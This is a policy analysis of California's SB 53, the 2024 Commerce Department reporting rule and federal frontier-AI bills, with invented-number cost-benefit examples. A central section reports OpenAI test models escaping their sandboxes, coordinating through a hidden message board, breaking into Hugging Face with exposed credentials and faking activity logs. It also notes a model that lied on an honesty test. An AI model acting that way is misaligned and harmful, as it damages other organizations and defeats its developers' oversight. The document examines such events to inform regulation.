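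Other developers have found narrower ways around their written commitments. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week after publishing it in August 2025, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the threshold didn't apply to coding models. In February 2026, with SB 53 in force, Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that more than doubled the older model's score on a reasoning test. Google told the Midas Project that its existing risk evaluations covered the upgrade. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety report. Gallagher infers that the upgraded mode was already running on the new model, though she has no direct proof. If so, Google may have owed a report seven days earlier.

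Dean Ball, an analyst who later joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 is better for not prescribing standards, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose the right ones. The dispute could also mean that the law is badly designed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills have failed while those that "mirror industrial practice have become law." That makes the political case for a law like SB 53 strong, but it also means that much of what the law requires was already in the baseline of an impact analysis, so high compliance would be a poor sign of lower risk.

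### Who checks

Most of SB 53's duties are hard to check from outside.

| Duty | Who could notice a violation | The record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Anyone | OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote one for legal purposes |
| Publish a risk summary with each model | Anyone who compares it with the framework | The Midas Project says three of OpenAI's lacked the promised tiers |
| Follow the framework | Mainly the company's staff | Disputed for GPT-5.3-Codex |
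| Report incidents | The company, its staff and sometimes the victim | Confidential, with the first anonymized summary due by January 1, 2027 |
| Send summaries of internal risks | The company and one state office | Confidential |

Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law had "no systematic way to verify compliance" and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both allegations against OpenAI later came from a watchdog group and reached the public through the press.

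The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, is more hopeful about the law. On November 10, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) published *Trust but Verify*, a study of the law's first year. They describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad policies, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

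The second half of that description is so far mostly an aim. The provisions the Assembly committee listed let the state receive documents and penalize violations, but not inspect developers or test their models. The attorney general can issue subpoenas and did so after the July breach. By the state's account, OpenAI responded with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may dispute that account, but it suggests that subpoenas have so far done little to help the state verify compliance.

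Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the law a "critical first step" but say that California must strengthen its system for evaluating AI models. They also want the state to prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Some of the study's contributors have since taken jobs that bear on how to read it. One is now at Anthropic, and another works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

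Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported in September that the state had passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. A certified verifier with access to OpenAI's internal records might have settled in a week whether GPT-5.3-Codex could act autonomously for long periods, or at least whether OpenAI had good grounds for thinking it couldn't. It would have been less help in deciding what the table meant. To settle that, California needs a court ruling, or a rule that an unclear passage in a company's framework binds the company to the stricter reading until it publishes a correction. Such a rule would cost the state almost nothing and would give developers a reason to find their own ambiguities before a release.

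Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also say the state must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. An analyst who assumed full compliance with the 15-day deadline would still have to ask which incidents the definition excludes. A model escaping its developer's control without injuring anyone may be one of them.

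## The July 2026 breach by OpenAI models in testing

In July 2026 two OpenAI models got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody was hurt, and a California official said SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI could therefore have complied with the law's reporting duty even though its models attacked another company.

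### How the models got out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on August 26, 2026, traces the attack mainly to an experimental model that the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its commercial models, played a smaller part.

OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. The test has 898 tasks, each requiring a model to exploit a software flaw to find a hidden answer. The company wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran many copies at once, each in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have had no internet access.

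The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have no known solution. Copies that got stuck rarely gave up. They found flaws in a service that the sandboxes shared, used it to leave messages for one another, and reached the internet through it. They then looked for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They found login credentials that people had left exposed online and got into the company's servers on the weekend of July 11. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 copies found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

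Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the company's public models or data. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire forensic specialists. GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private test data to a public page, and the OpenAI models used exposed credentials to log in to four accounts on other services. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI put a dollar figure on the harm in its announcement.

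### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, after the models had resumed attacking OpenAI's own network. OpenAI staff connected the two events the next day, and on July 21 OpenAI (2026) published a first account.

That announcement did not mention that OpenAI had seen warning signs since late May, when one of its teams noticed a model using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On July 4 the models' activity crashed the shared service. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages. The people leading the response did not know about the message board, and the company resumed its hacking tests.

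OpenAI already had software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after improving its monitoring with the incident in mind, so it may be too optimistic.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behavior at OpenAI's invitation. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which excludes the warning in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards or response had worked. Their report is good evidence about the models, but it can't show whether the company followed its own rules.

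### What SB 53 required that month

OpenAI had not released the experimental model, but that exempted it from only some of its duties. Under the law, as reproduced in the legal archive AGORA, a company must publish a risk summary only if it makes a model available to outsiders. It must follow its safety framework whether or not it does so, and the framework must cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight.

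| Duty | Did it apply to the experimental model? | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk summary at release | No, because OpenAI did not release it | Nothing to check |
| Follow the company's safety framework | Yes, for the internal risks the framework covers | California alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, but no court has ruled |
| Send the state summaries of internal risk assessments | Probably, though the law doesn't define "internal use" | Nothing, because the summaries are confidential |
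| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | No, according to the state | OpenAI told the public instead |

The law's reporting duty did not cover the breach. The theft of a model or the loss of control over one must be reported only if someone is killed or injured, and no one was. The duty also covers a catastrophic risk that materializes and causes harm, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

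The breach fit the definition of catastrophic risk in kind but was far too small to qualify. The definition includes cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision and models that evade their developer's control. At an Assembly hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

The provision on deception is harder to dismiss, because it requires no injury or damage. The law excludes only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to bring out hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. METR found that the models had faked parts of their activity logs, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot." A prosecutor could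 argue from these facts that OpenAI was required to report the incident to the state.

OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception, and that cheating on a test doesn't show a higher risk of mass death. These arguments would probably be enough to defeat a fine, but the state's conclusion is less final than it sounded, because Snow spoke sixteen days before OpenAI and METR published the details.

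No authority has found that OpenAI violated SB 53 in connection with the breach. At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

Other states have pursued OpenAI with ordinary consumer law. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that a group of states had demanded in August that OpenAI stop the testing that led to the hack. Alabama's attorney general's office announced a subpoena on August 21. California also has a binding agreement with OpenAI from 2025, when its attorney general approved the company's restructuring. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story, OpenAI agreed to security commitments including an internal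 committee to review each model.

### Whether the narrow law was a mistake

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure, undergo annual outside audits, and be able to shut a model down. In July 2026 Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local that abandoning SB 1047 had been a mistake and that the bill would have covered the breach.

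He may well be right about coverage, but it's less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the breach. OpenAI began stopping the tests the day its alarm went off, so it could already shut its models down, but before then it didn't know it needed to. An outside auditor might have asked which tests ran without monitoring, which could have exposed the gap. But an annual audit could also have missed a problem that grew from nothing in May to an attack in July.

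The case for a narrower law was partly that the danger was unproven. Eight members of Congress from California had called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical," a description that no longer fits models that escape and attack. Other arguments for narrowness have held up better. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 a light-touch bill that used transparency to hold the largest developers accountable. The idea of gathering evidence before setting standards came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Newsom had convened. The Legislature also wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier.

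Newsom objected to SB 1047 for a different reason, arguing that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. That is a strange defense of SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models and requires less of their developers. Newsom did admit that SB 53 "does a little, not enough," as quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

Politics also favored the narrow version. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists the Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and OpenAI among the opponents of even SB 53. They wanted a national policy instead. If the real alternative in 2025 was another veto, SB 53 should be compared with having no law, and it looks better in that comparison than it does against SB 1047.

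SB 53 could still have defined incidents more broadly without becoming SB 1047. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That's reasonable, since routine reports could overwhelm a small office. But the governor's office has since counted only "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped from testing and exploited weaknesses elsewhere, few enough for a state office to review.

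### OpenAI's request for mandatory monitoring

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the law it had opposed a year earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents and improve their cybersecurity throughout development.

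OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information. This definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but arguably leaves out the events of May and June, when the models were exploiting OpenAI's own systems and there was still time to prevent the attack.

By then OpenAI had already adopted the main requirement. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published three days earlier, says that the company now monitors all trial-and-error training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. A regulatory impact analysis should include that monitoring in the baseline, unless OpenAI would have dropped it later. Most of the amendment's new costs and benefits would fall on OpenAI's competitors.

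Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, complained to Fortune on this basis. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes him saying that the proposal would push more costs onto "smaller upstarts" and could create a "moat" around established companies. He added that the protections might be needed anyway. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules in 2025.

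OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Suppose one developer earns $20 billion a year and spends $1 billion on computing that the rule would cover, while another earns $600 million and spends $150 million. Monitoring would cost the larger company $200 million, or 1% of its revenue, and the smaller one $30 million, or 5%. Kimura is therefore probably right about the direction of the effect. But SB 53's main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, so startups would escape the cost unless legislators also lowered that threshold. Exempting startups would leave a gap if a small company trained a model that could do what OpenAI's did.

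### The pause on Astra

OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, its next major model, by pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra had no part in the breach, but on August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

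OpenAI had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the breach, and it delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity.

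The pause is some evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does. But it came a few weeks after an embarrassing attack, while state officials and Congress were watching, so nobody can tell how much the threshold contributed. The pause was also short. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some of their work or releases, but neither was stopping.

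OpenAI's evidence that Astra is safer comes from a test modeled on the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried to attack decoy systems in 56% of the trials, and Astra never did. That is encouraging, but a model that recognizes a decoy may behave differently when the target is real, just as some diesel cars polluted less in lab tests than on the road.

### California's next steps

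On November 18 the state proposed a much stricter approach. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes a report by the Government Operations Agency. The report recommends that the state, rather than each company, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and show that they could shut a model down. The state could cap the use of AI that designs its own successors and order a shutdown in an emergency.

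Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so others will decide whether these recommendations become law. Independent testing during development addresses the July gap most directly, because an outside tester could have asked about the unmonitored evaluations before anything went wrong. The shutdown power would not have helped until somebody noticed the attack. The effect of wider reporting depends on a definition missing from the announcement.

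Federal legislators could easily repeat California's mistake. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, citing the breach as a reason for it. According to the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports of loss of control only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," but the hack began in a structured test.

### Full compliance with a duty that misses the danger

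Suppose AI incidents would cause $1 billion of expected damage a year. A rule requires developers to report certain kinds of incident, and the reports let the authorities prevent 30% of the damage those kinds would otherwise cause. If the rule's definition covers a tenth of the expected damage, the rule saves $30 million a year at 100% compliance and $24 million at 80%. If it covers half, the rule saves $120 million even at 80% compliance. If it covers none, the rule saves nothing at any compliance rate.

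By the state's reading, OpenAI owed no report under SB 53 in July, so it complied fully with the reporting duty, but its compliance prevented nothing. An analyst who spent months refining the compliance rate for that duty would therefore have been estimating the wrong number.

The timing of reports is also a problem. When SB 53 passed, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explained that governments needed to hear about incidents to step in before they became catastrophes. But three of the law's four definitions of an incident apply only after a model has killed or injured people or done enormous damage, so reports under them may help prevent later catastrophes but come too late to prevent the first.

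A wider definition of a reportable incident might have helped. If a law had required a report whenever a model got out of its sandbox, and OpenAI's team had noticed an escape by May 31, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on June 15, almost four weeks before the attack. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services review reports and pass them to other parts of government, but gives it no power to stop a test. The report might have mattered most inside OpenAI, because someone senior would have had to sign it, and the people who restarted the tests in July might then have known about the message board.

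### What reports from several companies could add

One breach can't show how often models escape or which precautions fail most often. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own in the weeks around OpenAI's. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) describes Meta's, in which a model under development reached the internet and hacked another system because an outside testing company had set up the test wrongly. OpenAI's models had instead broken through a barrier that OpenAI had tested. A regulator with thirty such reports could see which cause was more common. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

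Reports could also keep companies from repeating each other's mistakes. Suppose five developers rely on a service with the same hidden flaw, and each has an independent 20% chance of a breach because of it this year. Without sharing, the expected number of breaches is one. If the first company to suffer a breach reports it at once and the other four fix the flaw, at most one breach can occur, with a probability of about 67%. Sharing would therefore prevent about a third of the expected breaches in the first year. However, sharing only protects against catastrophe if the first breach is small, as it was in July.

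California's experts had a similar idea in their 2025 report. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a law firm's summary of that report, mentions a public registry of AI incidents like those for aviation and pharmaceuticals. SB 53 has no such registry and provides no way to share one developer's reports with its rivals. The public gets an annual summary without names, and with so few companies it will be hard to make the summary detailed enough to be useful without revealing whose incident it was.

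Voluntary disclosure is a poor way to learn of such incidents. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not made public. Subpoenas and lawsuits followed OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, so the next company whose models escape without anyone outside noticing has a good reason to keep quiet.

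## The 2024 Commerce Department reporting proposal, with a worked analysis

The federal government proposed compulsory reporting by AI developers two years before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. On September 11, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), that would have required companies training very large models to report to the bureau every quarter. The notice also gave the bureau's count of the firms affected and the burden on them, so it shows how an agency handled compliance when it expected a handful of firms instead of 320,000.

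### What companies would have had to report

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had told the department to collect the information. The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand reports from industry for national defense. Its stated aim was therefore to learn whether the defense industry could depend on the most advanced models, and whether adversaries could steal them or use them to develop weapons.

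A company would have had to report if it planned a training run of more than 10^26 computing operations in the next six months, the threshold California later adopted. It would also have had to report any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. If a developer rented another company's cluster, the bureau could have compared the reports from both.

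Each quarter the company would email the bureau a list of what it planned. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover how the company protected its training runs and model weights, what its red-team tests had found, and what it had done about the findings. A company whose answers were incomplete would have 14 days to fix them. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, so it couldn't just stop responding.

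Given these details, it was reasonable to expect that nearly all required reports would be filed. EPA's greenhouse gas program, which works much the same way, had less than 2% noncompliance.

Better reporting would not by itself have made the models safer. The draft rule set no safety or reliability standards, required no tests, and gave the Bureau of Industry and Security no power to stop a model, although the bureau described the information in its announcement as "vital for ensuring these technologies meet stringent standards for safety and reliability." A company that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have had no result to report and would have complied in full.

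In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Hamza Chaudhry (2024) of the Future of Life Institute suggested improving the proposal with broader quarterly reports that would give a more valid picture of red-teaming, a registry of large collections of chips, and a confidential channel for workers. The channel was probably the most valuable of these, because an employee can tell the government that a test was rushed, which the employer won't report on a form.

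The reporting schedule was also too slow for an emergency. OpenAI's staff saw the first warning signs in late May 2026, but under the 2024 draft the company's next notification would not have been due until July 15, a few days after the models broke into Hugging Face. That notification would have listed planned training runs and clusters rather than escapes. OpenAI could have answered any follow-up questions as late as mid-August.

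### What the bureau estimated

The bureau expected the thresholds to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced technology companies." It estimated their combined burden at 5,000 hours a year, which is about 330 hours each for 15 companies or 1,000 hours each for five.

The notice contains no dollar cost, estimate of benefits or rate of noncompliance. Its burden figure of 5,000 hours covers all the new respondents, so the bureau in effect assumed that every company would file. The bureau classed the rule as significant, but at an assumed $200 an hour, those hours would cost $1 million, far below the $100 million a year that generally triggers a fuller analysis.

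Even a crude break-even analysis would have been informative here. Suppose, for illustration, that AI models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. Nobody knows the real figures, but with these the expected damage is $1 billion a year, so a rule that costs $1 million pays for itself if it removes a thousandth of the risk.

A reporting rule might reach the break-even figure even on pessimistic assumptions. If the reports revealed a fifth of the dangers in time, officials recognized a tenth of those, and they found a way to act on a tenth of the ones they recognized, the rule would remove 0.2% of the risk, twice the break-even figure.

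Collecting the information could itself add risk, which the bureau partly acknowledged when it called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. The answers would have described how every leading developer protected its models. If keeping them in one place raised the total risk by 0.2%, because they might be stolen, the rule's whole benefit would be gone, and a larger increase would make its effectiveness negative.

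### What became of the proposal

The public had until October 11, 2024, to comment on the proposed rule. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on January 20, 2025, before the department had issued a final version.

The idea returned in Congress on June 25, 2026, when a House member introduced a bill that would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). By then, though, most of the debate had moved on to testing and to government power over releases.

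### The federal proposals in December 2026

On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three serious bills on frontier AI that are now before Congress or in draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Sponsors | Who would test the models | Notable provision |
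|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organizations | A company needs approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

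The SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan one of the three. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, outlined plans for safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests AI models, make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think it is the strongest of the three, but they call the 18 months before most of its measures take effect a very long wait.

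None of the three would override stronger state laws, a change since the summer. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The original FRONTIER Act followed in July with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not joined the revised bill.

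Passage is uncertain. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects President Trump to veto anything they pass.

In June, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the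 FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then set out a tougher plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described in more detail:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
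- Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build the next one.
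- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei's plan goes well beyond the 2024 proposal, because officials could act on what they learned. It would also impose a much larger burden than 5,000 hours of paperwork.

### An analysis with invented numbers

An impact analysis of a testing rule could estimate its yearly benefit like this:

Annual benefit = D × Σ rᵢ × e × (cᵢ − vᵢ)

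D is the damage a catastrophe would do. For each firm i, rᵢ is the probability that its models cause the catastrophe in a given year, cᵢ is the share of its duties it carries out under the rule, and vᵢ is the share it would have carried out anyway. The effectiveness of the duties is e. Σ means that the analyst calculates the product for each firm and adds the results.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the rule covers six firms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, and another might join them. Full compliance costs each firm $10 million a year. Together, the six firms have a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage. One firm accounts for half of that risk, and each of the other five accounts for a tenth of it. For now, assume that no firm would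 do any of the work without the rule, so every vᵢ is zero.

The expected damage is $1 trillion × 0.1%, or $1 billion a year. If everyone complies, the benefit is $1 billion × e and the cost is $60 million, so the rule breaks even when e is 6%. If e is 20%, the benefit is $200 million and the net benefit is $140 million.

If the riskiest firm ignores the rule and pays nothing, the cost drops to $50 million, but the benefit halves to $500 million × e, so the break-even effectiveness rises to 10%. If all six firms pay in full but half of the work is only formal, such as tests not designed to find anything, the benefit is also $500 million × e. The cost stays at $60 million, so the break-even effectiveness is 12%.

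| Scenario | Firms complying | Yearly cost | Break-even effectiveness | Net benefit if e is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six do all the work | 100% | $60 million | 6% | $140 million |
| One of the five less risky firms does nothing | 83% | $50 million | 5.6% | $130 million |
| The riskiest firm does nothing | 83% | $50 million | 10% | $50 million |
| All six pay, but half the work is only formal | 100% on paper | $60 million | 12% | $40 million |

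Two scenarios with the same 83% compliance rate have net benefits that differ by $80 million. Scaling costs and benefits in proportion to the compliance rate, the shortcut that economists defended for the lead-paint and truck-driver rules, would give about $117 million, which matches neither scenario.

All the results in the table are positive, so with those numbers compliance affects only the size of the net benefit. If the total risk is 0.04% a year instead of 0.1%, full compliance still yields a net benefit of $20 million, but the rule has a net cost of $10 million if the riskiest firm does not comply, and $20 million if half the compliance work is only formal. The compliance assumption can determine whether a rule near its break-even point has a net benefit, and nobody knows how near that point an AI rule would be.

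The size of that uncertainty gives the skeptic a better argument. The compliance scenarios move the break-even effectiveness from about 6% to 12%. If the total risk were ten times lower, the break-even under full compliance would rise to 60%, and if it were ten times higher, it would fall to 0.6%. Refining the compliance estimate won't settle an argument about the probability of a catastrophe, which rule writers can't learn, but they can still influence compliance.

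An agency won't know which firm is riskiest either, but it can calculate how much of the risk one missing firm would have to account for before the rule stopped being worthwhile. At an effectiveness of 20%, that share is 75%, because the remaining quarter of the benefit, $50 million, would just cover the other five firms' costs. At 8%, it is 37.5%. Officials who can't name the riskiest firm may still be able to judge whether any single firm accounts for more than a third of the risk.

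Effectiveness also depends on whether the government finishes its evaluations on time. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized a framework in which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but can't block it, and the developer may release the model if CAISI misses a deadline. Suppose the six firms release 24 models a year, and an evaluation has its full effect only if CAISI finishes in time. If CAISI finishes 12, effectiveness falls from 20% to 10% and the net benefit falls to $40 million a year. If it finishes six, the net benefit falls to −$10 million a year, even though every company complies fully.

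### Whether one defector spoils the rule

Amodei argues for a binding law because "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public, even if other developers are careful. In the example, a noncompliant firm that accounts for a tenth of the risk reduces the benefit by a tenth, and the rule still has a net benefit of $130 million. By that arithmetic, one company's defection is serious only if its models are especially dangerous.

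But the arithmetic leaves out competition. It treats each firm's risk as fixed, whereas a company that skips a two-month round of tests may get ahead of its rivals and attract their customers. If its yearly risk doubled as a result, from 0.01% to 0.02%, expected damage would rise by $100 million and the rule's net benefit would fall from $130 million to $30 million. If its risk tripled, the rule would do more harm than good.

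This would be a strong reason to bind everyone to the rule and verify compliance, provided that the safety work slows companies down. If testing takes a few days, a defector gains little. A defector would gain much more by evading a mandatory waiting period or a cap on the pace of progress, so a rule with those provisions depends more on full compliance than a reporting rule does. An analysis of Amodei's plan therefore shouldn't assume the same compliance rate for all five elements.

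### How a good voluntary record cuts both ways

Frontier developers already do much of what the bills would require. The four that signed the White House commitments had publicly shown that they did 77% of the listed duties, and the share may be as high as 88% if private work counts. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described a voluntary September 2026 agreement between the White House and six firms on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the agreement's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

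A developer can rightly cite that record as evidence that it would obey a law, because a company that already runs the tests has the staff and habits for them. Its cᵢ should therefore be high. But the same record also raises vᵢ, and an analysis can credit the rule only with the difference between the two.

This example compares two industries of six firms each, with the same total risk as before and an effectiveness of 20%. In both, $2 million of each firm's $10 million pays for new reports to the government, which don't reduce risk by themselves. The other $8 million pays for safety work, and only the part of that work that firms weren't already doing counts toward the rule's cost.

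| | Weak voluntary record | Strong voluntary record |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work done anyway (v) | 20% | 80% |
| Safety work done under the rule (c) | 60% | 95% |
| Yearly benefit | $80 million | $30 million |
| Yearly cost | $31.2 million | $19.2 million |
| Net benefit | $48.8 million | $10.8 million |
| Break-even effectiveness | 7.8% | 12.8% |

The industry with the better record is safer and complies more, but the rule improves its safety less. The break-even figure also rises, because the reports cost the same even when the rule adds less safety work. An analyst who used the strong record to justify 95% compliance but left v at zero would report a net benefit of about $132 million, about twelve times the correct figure.

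State law also raises v. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* acknowledges that California and New York law already require the safety frameworks and model reports it wants Congress to require, so c − v would be small for a federal rule repeating them wherever companies obey the state laws. If a federal law overrode the state laws and required less, c could fall below v, making the benefit negative. Hashim made a related criticism, that Anthropic's October draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

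Some values of v will soon change. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's "SI Force" had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An agency drafting an audit requirement in January can find out how many did and should use that number instead of a guess made in the autumn.

The values also differ among firms. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before a new model may do research aimed at improving later models, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. A federal 14-day waiting period would add nothing at Anthropic. All of its benefit and most of its cost would come from companies that don't wait, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about a company's support for a rule it already follows.

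Amodei calls the way voluntary practices spread a "Race to the Top." Anthropic tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of its practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If he is right, v will rise without any law. He also writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which suggests he doesn't expect v to get high enough everywhere.

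Voluntary practices can also weaken over time. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI 2026). Several developers have already weakened their promises to pause. Suppose that in the strong-record industry v would drop by ten points a year without the rule, from 80% in the first year to 40% in the fifth, while c stays at 95%. The average gap is then 35 points instead of 15, and the average yearly benefit is $70 million instead of $30 million. Most of the estimated benefit then depends on the forecast decline in v, so the agency should publish and defend that forecast.

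### Why a rate from thousands of firms means little for six

Agencies borrow compliance rates from other industries, as EPA did when it took its 75% rate for renovators from construction sites. Suppose an analyst borrows a rate of 90% for frontier developers. If 320,000 renovators each had a 90% chance of complying, independently of one another, the share who complied would almost certainly be within a quarter of a point of 90%. With only six developers, the share can't be 90%. Under the same assumptions, there is a 53% chance that all six comply, a 35% chance that exactly one doesn't, and an 11% chance that two or more don't.

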